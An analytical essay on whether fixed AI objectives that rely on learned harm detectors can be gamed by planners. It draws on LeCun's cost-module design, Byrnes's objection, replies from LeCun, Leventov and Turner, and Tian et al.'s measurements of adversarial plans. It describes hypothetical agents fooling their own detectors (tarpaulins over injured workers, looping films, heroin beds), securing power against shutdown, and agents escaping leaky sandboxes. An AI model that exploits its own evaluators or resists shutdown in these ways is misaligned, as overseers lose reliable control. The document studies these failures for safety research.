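# Optimizing against learned harm detectors inside fixed AI objectives

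## Why a fixed objective has to call learned detectors

An agent that plans its actions needs an objective, a function that scores each possible outcome so that a search procedure can rank courses of action. Training usually shapes this function, and further training can change it, so some proposals for safer AI fix part of the objective in advance. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) called for "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". Engineers would write such a fixed objective module by hand and then lock it. An obvious first term is a penalty for harming people.

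A programmer can write that penalty in one line of code, adding 1,000 points for every person a plan injures. The addition and the constant are ordinary code and will always behave the same way, but nobody has managed to write the count of injured people that way. A robot's camera delivers a grid of a few million brightness values, and a programmer would have to specify which arrangements of those values show a person, or even a person with a broken leg. People appear at every angle, in any clothing, in bad light, and half hidden behind furniture. So programmers collect labeled pictures and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. The objective then calls this network, meaning it passes the network data and uses the number that comes back. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of research questions in the field, made the general point that a sophisticated objective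 has to refer to abstract concepts, that neural networks may have to learn those concepts, and that such networks can be open to adversarial inputs.

Even with an exact definition of harm, a fixed objective still needs the network to identify the facts the definition applies to. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes roughly that an event harms someone when it causes an outcome whose utility falls below a default level. It defines "causes" using a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) also uses a causal model, to compare how well off a person is with how well off that person would have been under a default action. A programmer could write either definition into a fixed module, but both start from variables that already have values. In one example from Beckers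 and colleagues, a military drone has to choose its target near two neighboring camps, one of refugees and one of rebels, without a clear identification, and it bombs the refugees. The definition can classify that as harm, but the drone would need some other way to identify which camp holds the refugees.

Robots built for casualty work illustrate how hard this missing step is. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, teams send robots into mock disasters to find and assess victims. In *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025) could estimate breathing and heart rate partly with conventional signal processing on radar returns. But for wounds they compared three trained image systems and used each where it did best. The best accuracy was about 84% for head trauma but only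 50.5% for severe bleeding, which is about what a coin flip would achieve on a yes-or-no question. These models were small enough to run on the robot, and larger ones would presumably do better.

The training data are a harder problem. Researchers can't ethically injure people to collect data, so harm detectors will often have learned from imitations of harm. Hughes and colleagues put wound make-up on volunteers and manikins, about 500 "victims" by the second year. *ATRACT* (2026), a casualty-assessment system that combines drone video with wearable sensors, had no realistic heart and breathing data from injured people and used augmented recordings instead. It recognized casualties' actions with 85.7% accuracy, but its developers still describe it as limited for battlefield use.

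Hand-written knowledge does help. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, turned the advice of three emergency-medicine experts into a network of probabilities, which included the near certainty that a leg amputation causes severe bleeding. Over 20 casualties in two field runs, the share of findings the robots got right rose from 14% to 53%. Most of that gain came from the robots offering more findings, 171 of a possible 180 instead of 55. Accuracy among the findings they offered rose only from 46% to 56%. But every input to this network came from a separate trained model, so it could infer bleeding from an amputation only if a model had reported the amputation.

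Engineers can sometimes avoid recognition by writing the rule around something cruder than "person" or "injury". *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi's software had lost track of her, but its programmers had set it to treat unidentified "occupied space" ahead as a possible pedestrian, so it braked hard, though too late to avoid hitting her. That rule did not require the software to recognize her, but a car that brakes for every unidentified object will also brake for harmless ones.

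The car's next action did depend on recognition. The software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and its programmers had decided that after a side impact the car should pull out of the traffic lane. The car followed that rule exactly, dragging the woman 20 feet as it pulled over. Her legs were partly in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software did not recognize them as a trapped pedestrian.

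### One planning cycle

Planning requires the objective to score possible futures as well as the present. Suppose a warehouse robot must bring a crate to a loading door while a worker kneels in the aisle. The cycle below is a form of model predictive control.

1. A trained network, the encoder, turns the camera image into a vector of numbers, the latent state, which represents the scene in compressed form.
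2. The planner proposes a batch of action sequences, at first more or less at random: straight down the aisle, around the shelves, a pause and then the aisle.
3. A second trained network, the world model, takes the latent state and the first action of a sequence and predicts the next latent state. It repeats this for each later action.
4. The objective scores every predicted sequence. Here the cost is the distance from the crate to the door at the end, plus 1,000 times the injury probability that the detector reports, summed over the predicted states.
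5. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, proposes new ones that resemble them, and returns to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds the robot acts, takes a new image and starts again.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a standard planner that draws 9,000 action sequences, 300 in each of 30 rounds, and refits its proposals to the 30 best-scoring sequences after each round. Designs vary in how much of the winning plan the robot then carries out. In LeCun's design, as summarized in slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2024), the agent outputs only the first action.

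In step 4, locking the module protects the sum, the weight of 1,000 and the instruction to consult the detector. Engineers may also freeze the detector's weights, but training produced those weights, and the detector's input comes from two other trained networks.

### How the score can be wrong

Even when the predicted state is accurate and the crate is about to hit the worker, the detector can still report a low probability of injury. This kind of error usually happens when a scene is unlike the training data, and a change of clothing may be enough to cause it. Automotive Dive reported on tests in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety varied pedestrians' clothing and the lighting in front of three 2023 car models. Reflective strips, which help human drivers see a pedestrian at night, hindered the automatic braking of some of the cars. A learning agent can also reach unfamiliar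 scenes through its own actions. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a robot that trains on the output of a success classifier can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training set, which the classifier then wrongly labels a success. According to the paper, fully fixing this would require examples of failure that cover the entire space of states.

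A prediction error arises earlier, in the world model. Suppose the crate would hit the worker, but the model predicts it will miss by a few inches. Even a flawless detector will correctly report no injury in the predicted scene, so more detector training doesn't help. The Cruise software had this kind of gap. Koopman recounts that it was tracking both the other car and the pedestrian before they collided, but did not predict that a collision would change the motion of either.

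Someone can also arrange the real sensor input to mislead the detector. An outsider might hang up a printed pattern that a classifier misreads. The agent might do something similar, as when a robot lowers its injury count by throwing a tarpaulin over an injured worker. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a milder example, a cleaning robot whose objective counts the office as clean once the robot closes its eyes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes fooling the scoring model with crafted inputs from tampering with the scoring process, for instance with its observations, its code or the memory register that holds the score. A more accurate model can in principle prevent the fooling, but tampering may call for more secure software and hardware.

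The same paper points out that an agent has to find actions that produce the misleading scene, whereas researchers attacking an image classifier can set every pixel directly. This constrains a robot with a tarpaulin, but the constraint seems weaker during planning, because a candidate plan only has to lead to a misleading *predicted* state. The only check on whether the world could ever be in that state is the world model, which has errors of its own.

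### Why search makes rare errors common

The Cruise taxi's errors were accidents, since nothing in it was looking for scenes that its software would misread. A search can find such errors without any intent, and the clearest illustration comes from image recognition. Tian and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and optimized a mosaic of color blocks to raise the classifier's score for one category. The result is still a mosaic of color blocks, but the classifier labels it a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

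An input like this, which a search finds and a model scores confidently but wrongly, is called an adversarial example. The term first described photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice, but the broader sense matters here. Tian and colleagues apply it to planning, with the action sequence in place of the image, the goal in place of the category, and the predicted cost in place of the classifier's score. An adversarial plan is then one that the model predicts will succeed but that fails when the agent carries it out. They explain that a planner arrives at such plans because it keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted costs, and some of those costs are low only because the model has underestimated them. They also measured this effect in released world models.

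Good average accuracy gives only limited protection against this. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low average error limits the worst-case damage. But a learned reward can have a low error on its test data and still produce behavior far worse than the best available once an agent optimizes against it, mainly because optimization moves the agent away from those data.

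The risk can grow quickly with the number of plans the planner considers. Suppose that 10% of candidate plans would injure someone and that the detector misses 1% of these, each independently. One candidate in a thousand is then harmful and unflagged. Suppose also that any such plan outscores every safe one, perhaps because the shortest route to the loading door passes through where the worker is standing. The planner then picks a harmful plan whenever at least one of its *n* candidates is harmful and unflagged, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

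| Candidates | Expected number of unflagged harmful plans | Chance that the planner picks one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to a million would not change the table, since an unflagged plan receives no penalty. A better detector would help, but it has to improve as fast as the search grows. To hold the risk at 10% with 10,000 candidates, the miss rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01%.

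The result depends heavily on its assumptions, and the first one to question is that the detector's misses are independent. If the detector misses every harmful plan in 1% of scenes, such as those with strong backlight, and none in the rest, its average miss rate is still 1%. The planner then does harm in about 1% of scenes whether it considers 100 candidates or 10,000, so more search no longer raises the overall risk, although harm is close to certain in a backlit aisle.

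Correlation between the detector's misses can also make matters worse. The table treats each candidate as an independent draw, but a planner of the kind Tian and colleagues studied draws each new round near the top-scoring candidates from the previous one. If the detector also misses plans that resemble a missed plan, finding one such plan in an early round can shift the whole search toward it.

The other assumption is that harmful plans do better at the task than safe ones. If they did equally well, the planner would pick a harmful plan about once in 900 searches, however long it searched, because unflagged harmful plans make up 0.1% of candidates and safe plans make up 90%. If harmful plans did worse, longer searches would make that outcome rarer still. This is a reason for optimism about many everyday tasks. It is less reassuring for the situations where the penalty matters most, in which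 injuring someone would otherwise make the task easier.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a more general case, in which an outcome's score is its true value plus an error, and only outcomes that score above a threshold are kept. If the error is independent of the true value and large errors become rare fast enough, the remaining outcomes get better without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true value has no ceiling. If very large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution) and true value has a lighter tail, the remaining outcomes are eventually no better than average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for an agent that picks the best of *n* candidates. Under its assumptions about the tail, the score grows only as a power of the logarithm of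 *n*, and the severe form of the failure does not appear.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two language reward models they tested, but they add that error and true value do not seem to be independent in practice. A harm detector's misses are certainly not independent of true value, because only a harmful plan can escape a penalty it deserved.

The arithmetic leaves two questions open. The first is whether real planners, searching against real detectors and world models, find the errors, or whether correlated mistakes and modest payoffs mostly prevent this. The second is what a fixed objective guarantees. LeCun says in his lecture that guardrail objectives can make AI systems "safe by construction", but when trained networks decide where a penalty applies, it is not obvious what the penalty guarantees about an agent's conduct, even if training cannot change the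 penalty itself.

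## LeCun's hardwired cost module and the objection that planners will fool it

LeCun had published the design behind his Harvard lecture two years earlier, in a position paper on OpenReview. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides an agent into six modules. The perception module, world model and actor correspond to the encoder, world model and planner in the warehouse example. A cost module turns each state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and likens to discomfort. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

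### Inside the cost module

The cost of a state *s* is the sum of a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, LeCun's version of the fixed objective module. It is a weighted sum, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s), and each term gives the agent one drive. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change this module, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". TC, the trainable cost or critic, is a weighted sum of learned terms. The configurator sets the weights in both sums, so the drives stay fixed while their relative importance can change from task to task.

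The critic lets the planner avoid looking far ahead with the world model, which takes a lot of computation. Suppose the warehouse robot leaves a crate on a wobbly stack, and a minute later the crate falls on someone. The intrinsic cost is low when the robot lets go and high when the crate hits the person. The memory stores both moments, and training adjusts the critic to predict the later cost from the earlier state, for instance by minimizing the squared difference between IC(s_τ₊δ) and TC(s_τ), where τ is the earlier time and δ the delay. After enough such cases, the critic assigns a high cost to wobbly stacks, and the planner can avoid them without simulating the whole minute. The critic therefore learns about harm only from the intrinsic cost.

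A programmer could write some of the intrinsic terms LeCun suggests directly, because they concern the robot's own body: excessive force on a joint, dangerous heat, a low battery. Other terms are social, and would make the agent seek human company, find people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant, and feel good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", which LeCun offers as a way to motivate empathy. He gives no procedure for computing the social terms. For the reasons given earlier, any procedure would need learned detectors of praise, pain and joy. Even the battery term depends partly on learning during planning, because the module then scores the charge that the world model predicts.

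LeCun has described the cost function both as learned and as known. In his 2022 paper, he wrote that the scheme differs from classical control engineering because the world model and the cost function are learned. Dawid and LeCun (2023) wrote in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that it differs from reinforcement learning because the cost function is known. Both descriptions are defensible, since the critic is learned and the intrinsic cost is fixed. A term for human pain fits neither description well, because engineers would have to train it and then lock it.

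### Planning by gradient

LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how the final cost would change if any of its inputs changed slightly. The actor can then improve a plan by repeatedly nudging each action in the direction that lowers the cost. This is usually much faster than guessing, although LeCun allows for tree search and other methods when the cost jumps abruptly.

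For the warehouse robot, the cost of a predicted state was the distance D(s) left to the door plus 1,000 times the injury probability p(s) that the detector reports. If *a* is one of the actions, the effect of a small change in it is

dC/da = (dD/ds + 1,000 × dp/ds) × ds/da

The world model supplies ds/da, the effect of the action on the predicted state, and the detector supplies dp/ds. The actor can lower *p* by steering the crate away from the worker, or by finding a variation of the plan in which the crate still hits the worker but the detector reports little danger for the predicted state. The formula does not distinguish between these two improvements. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to a million makes both the pull toward safer plans and the pull toward the detector's errors a thousand times stronger.

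Researchers who attack image classifiers use the same calculation to adjust pixels instead of actions. An attacker normally has to obtain or approximate the classifier's gradients, but LeCun's design gives them to the actor.

The agent also does not consult the cost module before every action. LeCun calls deliberate planning Mode-2, and he adds a faster Mode-1, in which a trained policy chooses an action directly from the current state without using the world model or the cost module. The policy learns by imitating Mode-2 plans. This is sensible for routine work, but if the planner found a plan that exploited a detector error, training could teach the policy to repeat it.

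### From social drives to guardrails

By July 2023, LeCun was calling the design "Objective-Driven AI" in his slides (LeCun, 2023). He later added the term "guardrail objectives" for cost terms that apply whatever task the agent is doing. He gave examples in an August 2025 LinkedIn post about neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes the post as saying that engineers should hardwire AI systems to act only toward the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun also wanted simpler rules, such as not running people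 over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

The simpler rules improve on "find their pain unpleasant". A rule about swinging an arm needs detectors for people, distance and knives, and engineers can collect training pictures of all three without hurting anyone. They can also set the rule to trigger too often, as Cruise's programmers did when they made their taxi brake for any unidentified object. But low-level rules cover only the harms that someone thought of. The arm rule wouldn't stop a robot from putting a crate on a wobbly stack when nobody is nearby, even though the crate could later fall on someone. Empathy and submission are meant to cover the rest, but they bring back the hard problems of recognizing what a person feels and which person's instructions count.

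The words "subject to" may also mark a mathematical change. In the 2022 formula, human pain is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. A constraint would instead make the planner discard every plan whose predicted injury probability exceeds, say, 1%, however quickly the plan delivers the crate. That removes one way for the agent to cause harm that it predicts, but a plan that the detector wrongly scores at 0.1% would still pass the constraint, just as it would have escaped the penalty.

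LeCun has kept making the broader claim since then. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in the Language Log post *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasted this with fine-tuning language models. He has since founded AMI Labs to build world models, and it has raised over a billion dollars. According to its website, AMI Labs is developing agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails", for uses that include robotics, healthcare and industrial control. The statement does not specify the guardrails.

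LeCun made a different safety argument in his April 2026 lecture in Providence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. He has a point, since an agent that foresees an accident has a chance to avoid it, and one that tests plans in a world model needs fewer risky trials in the real world. But the agent still needs a way to recognize that a predicted outcome is an accident.

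### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like designs, examined the 2022 paper's description of the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He quoted every specific detail and concluded that the description was too vague to evaluate as it stood, so he guessed how engineers might build the social terms and invited LeCun to correct him.

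In Byrnes's version, a robot moves about more or less at random while recording video and sound. The engineers pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The engineers combine the ratings into a weighted average, with pain counting negatively, and train a neural network to predict this average for any frame. Byrnes calls the network the Prosociality Score Model. The engineers freeze its weights and place it in the intrinsic cost, next to the terms for battery level and curiosity.

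Byrnes gives two examples of how this might go wrong, each a different kind of failure. In one, the agent straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, and in their delirium they thank it continually. The scene would get the highest scores for company, interaction, joy and praise, and zero for pain. The score model's five scores would all be correct, so the fault is in the choice of what to score.

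One commenter on the post proposed the better question of how people today would judge the outcome if they were well informed and not coerced or manipulated. Most people would presumably reject the heroin beds. But a fixed module can't poll them about every imagined future, so it would need a learned predictor of their judgments, and the quality of that predictor would matter again.

Byrnes's other example involves a faulty detector. The agent comes across films of happy people, and the score model responds to them as it would to real happy people, so the agent starts making films. While changing the settings in an editing program, it discovers that certain textures push the score far above anything in ordinary life, and it plays the result on a loop. The agent has found an adversarial example for a frozen network inside itself. Byrnes admits that this doesn't sound very frightening until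 the agent realizes that people might switch the film off.

His general argument is that two learned components have to judge situations unlike their training data. The score model has to extend its ratings from the labeled frames to whatever the agent later perceives. The critic has to extend its estimates from costs the agent has already experienced to plans nobody has tried. The agent's search makes this problem worse by selecting for plans that mistakenly get a low cost. Byrnes points out that such a plan would look to the agent like a brilliant new idea.

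Training can correct the critic's errors but not those of the frozen score model, which makes the film example worse than it first appears. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts that a strange plan will have a low cost. If the agent carries out the plan, the intrinsic cost turns out high, the memory records it, and training makes the critic less likely to repeat the mistake, though the plan may already have injured someone. When the agent plays its edited film, however, the intrinsic cost really is low. The memory records a success, and the critic learns that opening the editing program leads to low costs. Further training therefore makes the critic better at leading the agent back to the score model's error.

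A commenter objected that Byrnes had the inputs wrong, since LeCun's intrinsic cost receives latent states rather than video frames. Byrnes accepted that this might make the score model generalize somewhat better. But people would then have to label latent states, which no one can read directly. If the agent perceives someone who is physically comfortable but mentally distressed, the right label may depend on which aspect the vector represents. Byrnes also asked how a frozen module could keep working while training keeps changing the latent states it receives.

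Part of his case does not depend on detectors. A program can read a battery gauge exactly, but an agent that penalizes a low charge has a reason to secure its own power supply if people might decline to recharge it. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. It explains how a harmless film loop could lead to conflict, and a perfect harm detector might prevent that conflict, so the two parts of the objection strengthen each other.

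Byrnes's argument gives good support to his cautious claim that nobody has described an intrinsic cost that gives us strong reason to expect a safe agent. In the comments he also makes a far bolder claim, that the paper's vague proposal will "almost definitely" lead to AIs that want to kill us. The film example isn't enough to support that claim, because it shows how a search could exploit the score model, but not how often one would, or that the exploit would usually be dangerous.

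Byrnes has since extended the argument to agents whose reward function keeps learning. In April 2025 he published a post with nearly the same title about *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay in which the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest that a reward network could adapt to user feedback. Unlike a frozen network, such a network could unlearn an error once users notice it, but the agent would then have a reason to influence what users notice and report. In December 2025 Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions, so he evidently still considered the problem unsolved.

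### LeCun's reply: guardrails are ordinary engineering

The objection assumes that the detector has serious errors and that the planner will reach them. LeCun in effect denies that the detector will be fooled often enough to matter. He gave his fullest answer in a public interview with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said an objective-driven system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", which makes the architecture safe by construction. He conceded that designing or training guardrails that actually prevent dangerous behavior is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. He expects engineers to solve it through decades of refinement, as they did with jet engine reliability. By then, he expects the chance that an AI system harms someone to be about as small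 as the chance that the next airliner you board blows up.

Thompson replied that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that medical AI and driver-assistance systems also need testing and government approval. He repeated the comparison in Seoul in October 2026, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to Park's report for the Korean outlet iNews24, *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (2026).

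This argument has a lot of merit. Engineers made airliners safer by investigating crashes, fixing the causes and keeping records, without having proved the first ones safe from first principles. LeCun also expects progress toward human-level AI to be gradual, passing through systems about as intelligent as a rat or a cat, which would leave time to find faulty guardrails while the consequences are still small.

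The engine analogy fails because a planner searches for whatever lowers the cost, whereas the heat, vibration and bird strikes that an engine must survive are not directed at its weakest blade. A better planner searches harder, so a detector that passed its tests with last year's planner may fail with this year's. If only one candidate plan in a million is harmful and unflagged, the earlier arithmetic implies that a test planner that considers 1,000 independent candidates picks a harmful plan in about one search out of 1,000. An engineer who runs a hundred searches then has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A planner that considers ten million candidates picks a harmful plan almost every time. Gradual progress helps only if engineers repeat the tests at each new level of search, and it helps less if the errors appear only at a level where they are already dangerous.

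LeCun also blames recent accidents on bad engineering. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done what they were asked to do, inside sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". Better sandboxes might well have held, but the people who built the leaky ones presumably expected the same of theirs, and found out otherwise when capable agents ran in them. The comparison with LeCun's own design is loose, because those agents were not built around guardrail objectives.

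Another response to the objection is that a better-trained detector would not be fooled. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested starting with a network trained on enormous amounts of video and text, and using it to estimate how a person would feel in a situation. Byrnes replied that he had already assumed something like this, since engineers routinely pretrain a network before fitting it to labels. Today's models have learned far more about human feelings than a network trained only on labeled robot footage would, so the five-question score model is probably too weak an example. Broader training should remove many of the errors, perhaps including the confusion between people and films of people. But a planner that can find even one remaining error can still exploit it.

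### Leventov's reply: keep people able to follow the agent

Roman Leventov, who had commented on drafts of Byrnes's post, accepted much of the objection and proposed changes to the architecture. In May 2023 he published *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, whose title refers to the type of world model LeCun favors. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, he suggested training separate networks to translate the agent's latent states into human-readable text. He also proposed an "altruism controller", another module concerned with how the agent treats others.

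Leventov does not consider freezing especially important. He sees an immutable module as one that learns very slowly, only as fast as engineers release new versions. He would also slow down the upper levels of the world model, so that the critic, the translators and people's understanding of the agent could keep up. He thinks these levels might have to stay much the same for five years at a time.

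Slow learning would handle drift, which answers Byrnes's question about how a frozen module can keep reading latent states that change. It would not fix an error already in the detector, because the actor can find such an error without any weights changing. Five years is also a long time for an agent whose main appeal is supposed to be fast learning.

The translators are more promising, but they are learned networks and can be wrong too. If the cost module uses the translated text to score plans, the actor's search will favor plans that the translator describes in reassuring terms. If only human overseers read the text, the search does not directly select for plans that fool the translator, so the translator may still describe a plan that fools the harm detector as "crate strikes worker". But people can read only a few of the thousands of plans that an actor considers, and they would have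 to read the chosen one before the robot moves. Leventov wrote that he did not know how to start training the translators alongside the critic, though he expected the problem to be surmountable.

Later that month he published a second proposal, to train the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model. The more the agent copies good behavior instead of searching for low costs, the less it optimizes against any detector. This is close to the argument, which another researcher had already made at length, that the planner would not look for errors in the first place.

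### Turner's reply: a well-built agent would not look

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made that argument in a series of posts in November 2022, before Byrnes wrote his. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner agreed that an agent built to find the plans an evaluator scores highest has an incentive to fool the evaluator, and he doubted that anyone could build one robust enough to withstand this. He concluded that designers should stop building such agents, and that the problem comes from the design and is not an unavoidable part of making AI safe.

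He illustrated this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A child who cares about her judgment gains something by deceiving her, but one who cares about the work itself has no reason to, and may even take steps to avoid being deceived.

In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner went on to argue that values do not have to give the right answer for every conceivable input. A father's love for his daughter affects what he does when she is ill or late home. Some bizarre video might trigger the same feeling more strongly than she ever could, but he isn't searching for one, and if he heard of it he would have good reason to avoid it. His love only has to work in the situations he gets into, which he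 helps to choose.

Byrnes accepts a version of this. He notes that the agent wouldn't necessarily arrange the heroin beds just because they would score well, just as he isn't trying to obtain heroin, which would presumably score well with his own brain's reward system. A plan has to appeal to the agent as it is now, before the reward arrives. The film example is therefore more convincing, because each small step makes sense given what the agent has learned so far. It watches a film, gets a good score, tries a few settings and keeps the ones that score better, without ever setting out to fool anything.

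Turner's reply does not work as a defense of LeCun's design, though. LeCun's actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest total cost, and Turner advises against building agents of this kind. The world model might correctly represent that the happy people are only in a film. But the actor responds to the cost, which depends on the score model's output, so this knowledge does not affect the choice unless another term uses it. Such a term would need a detector for self-deception, and the planner could then search for plans that fool that detector too. Turner's argument is better read as advice to build a different agent, and it leaves open how to train one whose values work as he describes.

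One compromise is to keep the search but penalize states unlike the training data. Byrnes sees "a kernel of a promising research direction" in this, but warns that the obvious versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn, make new connections and do research. Such a penalty would also conflict with LeCun's design, because one of the drives he suggests for the intrinsic cost is curiosity, which rewards the agent for entering new situations so that the world model trains on more varied data. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are, and that when the outcome of an action is uncertain they should take the action and learn from the result. This suits his example of an infant dropping toys from a high chair, but in a warehouse the same estimate of uncertainty would be more useful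 as a reason to hold back.

Limited search might provide some of the same protection by accident. A planner that starts from habitual actions and makes only small improvements may rarely leave the region where its detectors work. LeCun's actor can start this way, since the Mode-1 policy can supply the first draft of a plan. But the actor then revises the draft until the predicted cost stops falling, and how far it moves from familiar plans depends on how much doing so lowers that cost.

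## Planners that fool frozen world models

Tian and colleagues measured how plans change as the search continues. They ran standard planners on three world models that other researchers had trained and released, without training the models further. LeCun co-authored the papers behind all three, so the models are reasonable stand-ins for part of his design.

The most striking results came from a model that Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) described in *DINO-WM*. Its encoder is a general-purpose image network, which they froze. A second network, the predictor, learned how actions change the latent state. For a task called Wall, it learned from 1,920 random walks by a dot on a floor plan with two rooms. At test time the dot starts in one room, and the planner receives a picture of it standing in the other. The planner has to find a series of moves that takes the dot through the door. The cost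 of a plan is a squared distance between two latent states:

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_T is the latent state the model predicts for the end of the plan, and z_g is the latent state of the goal image. The formula is fixed, but trained networks compute both of its inputs.

### The cross-entropy method

The main planner in these tests was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps the 30 best-scoring ones. A Wall plan has 25 moves, each with a horizontal and a vertical part, so each sequence is a list of 50 numbers. The planner draws each number at random from a bell curve. After each round, it resets that curve using the number's mean and spread across the 30 sequences it kept.

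If most of the 30 candidates kept from the first round begin with a hard push to the right, most of the candidates in the second round will too. After 30 rounds, the planner returns the means as its plan.

This search is much stronger than you would expect from its 9,000 candidates. In an idealized version, each round samples only from the best tenth of the plans that the previous round could have produced. After thirty rounds, it would produce plans that the starting distribution would produce about once in 10³⁰ draws. Plans that rare might be excellent, or the model might be wrong about them in an unusual way.

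### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian and colleagues ran CEM on 148 Wall problems and executed its current plan in the simulator after every round. The share of problems solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. On Wall and two other tasks they studied closely, it ended 30 to 200 times lower than it began.

LeCun says an objective-driven system can only accomplish its objective. In a sense this planner did so, since it made the predicted cost very low, but the dot often finished on the wrong side of the wall.

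The planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, but in the last round its plan failed on 64 of those 122. Tian and colleagues call this share, 52%, the adversarial rate. They could compare the predicted costs of the working and failing plans on 61 problems, and in every case the planner had replaced the working plan with a failing one that the model gave a lower cost.

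They also executed 50 candidates from a single round to see how closely predicted costs tracked true costs. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but at round 20 only 44% did. So early in the search, a plan with a lower predicted cost usually has a lower true cost, but later the planner selects mostly on the model's errors.

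The effect varied a lot across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the rate was at most 8%, and it was zero for DINO-WM in a simple maze and in pushing a T-shaped block to a target. The highest rate, 68%, came from Wall with a different planner, MPPI, which averages all the candidates and gives better-scoring ones more weight. The rate was 16% for a robot arm moving a cube with CEM, and 47% for a two-jointed arm reaching for a target pose.

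In the earlier arithmetic, the risk grew with the number of independent candidates. On Wall, tripling the candidates in each round did no measurable harm. Success went from 39% to 45%, a difference that could be chance. Doubling the number of rounds instead lowered success to 28%, although that search drew fewer candidates in total than the one with tripled candidates. This fits the earlier point that each round builds on the one before.

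### Why the failures look like successes

Tian and colleagues tested whether a bad plan can be caught by inspecting the future that the model predicts for it. They used problems that CEM had already solved at some round, where each later plan had either kept working or turned adversarial. They graded each warning score by the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. A perfect warning score would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5.

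The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. Distance from the training data, a standard test for unfamiliar inputs, scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

These scores fail because the planner searched for a plan whose predicted ending matches the goal picture, which shows an ordinary scene. The predicted ending of an adversarial plan is therefore ordinary too. On Wall, all but one of these endings lay as close to the training data as real images do, and on the cube task 95% did. This weakens the case for the proposal to penalize predicted states unlike the training data, at least in its simplest form. A flawless harm detector wouldn't help either, because it can only judge the predicted scene.

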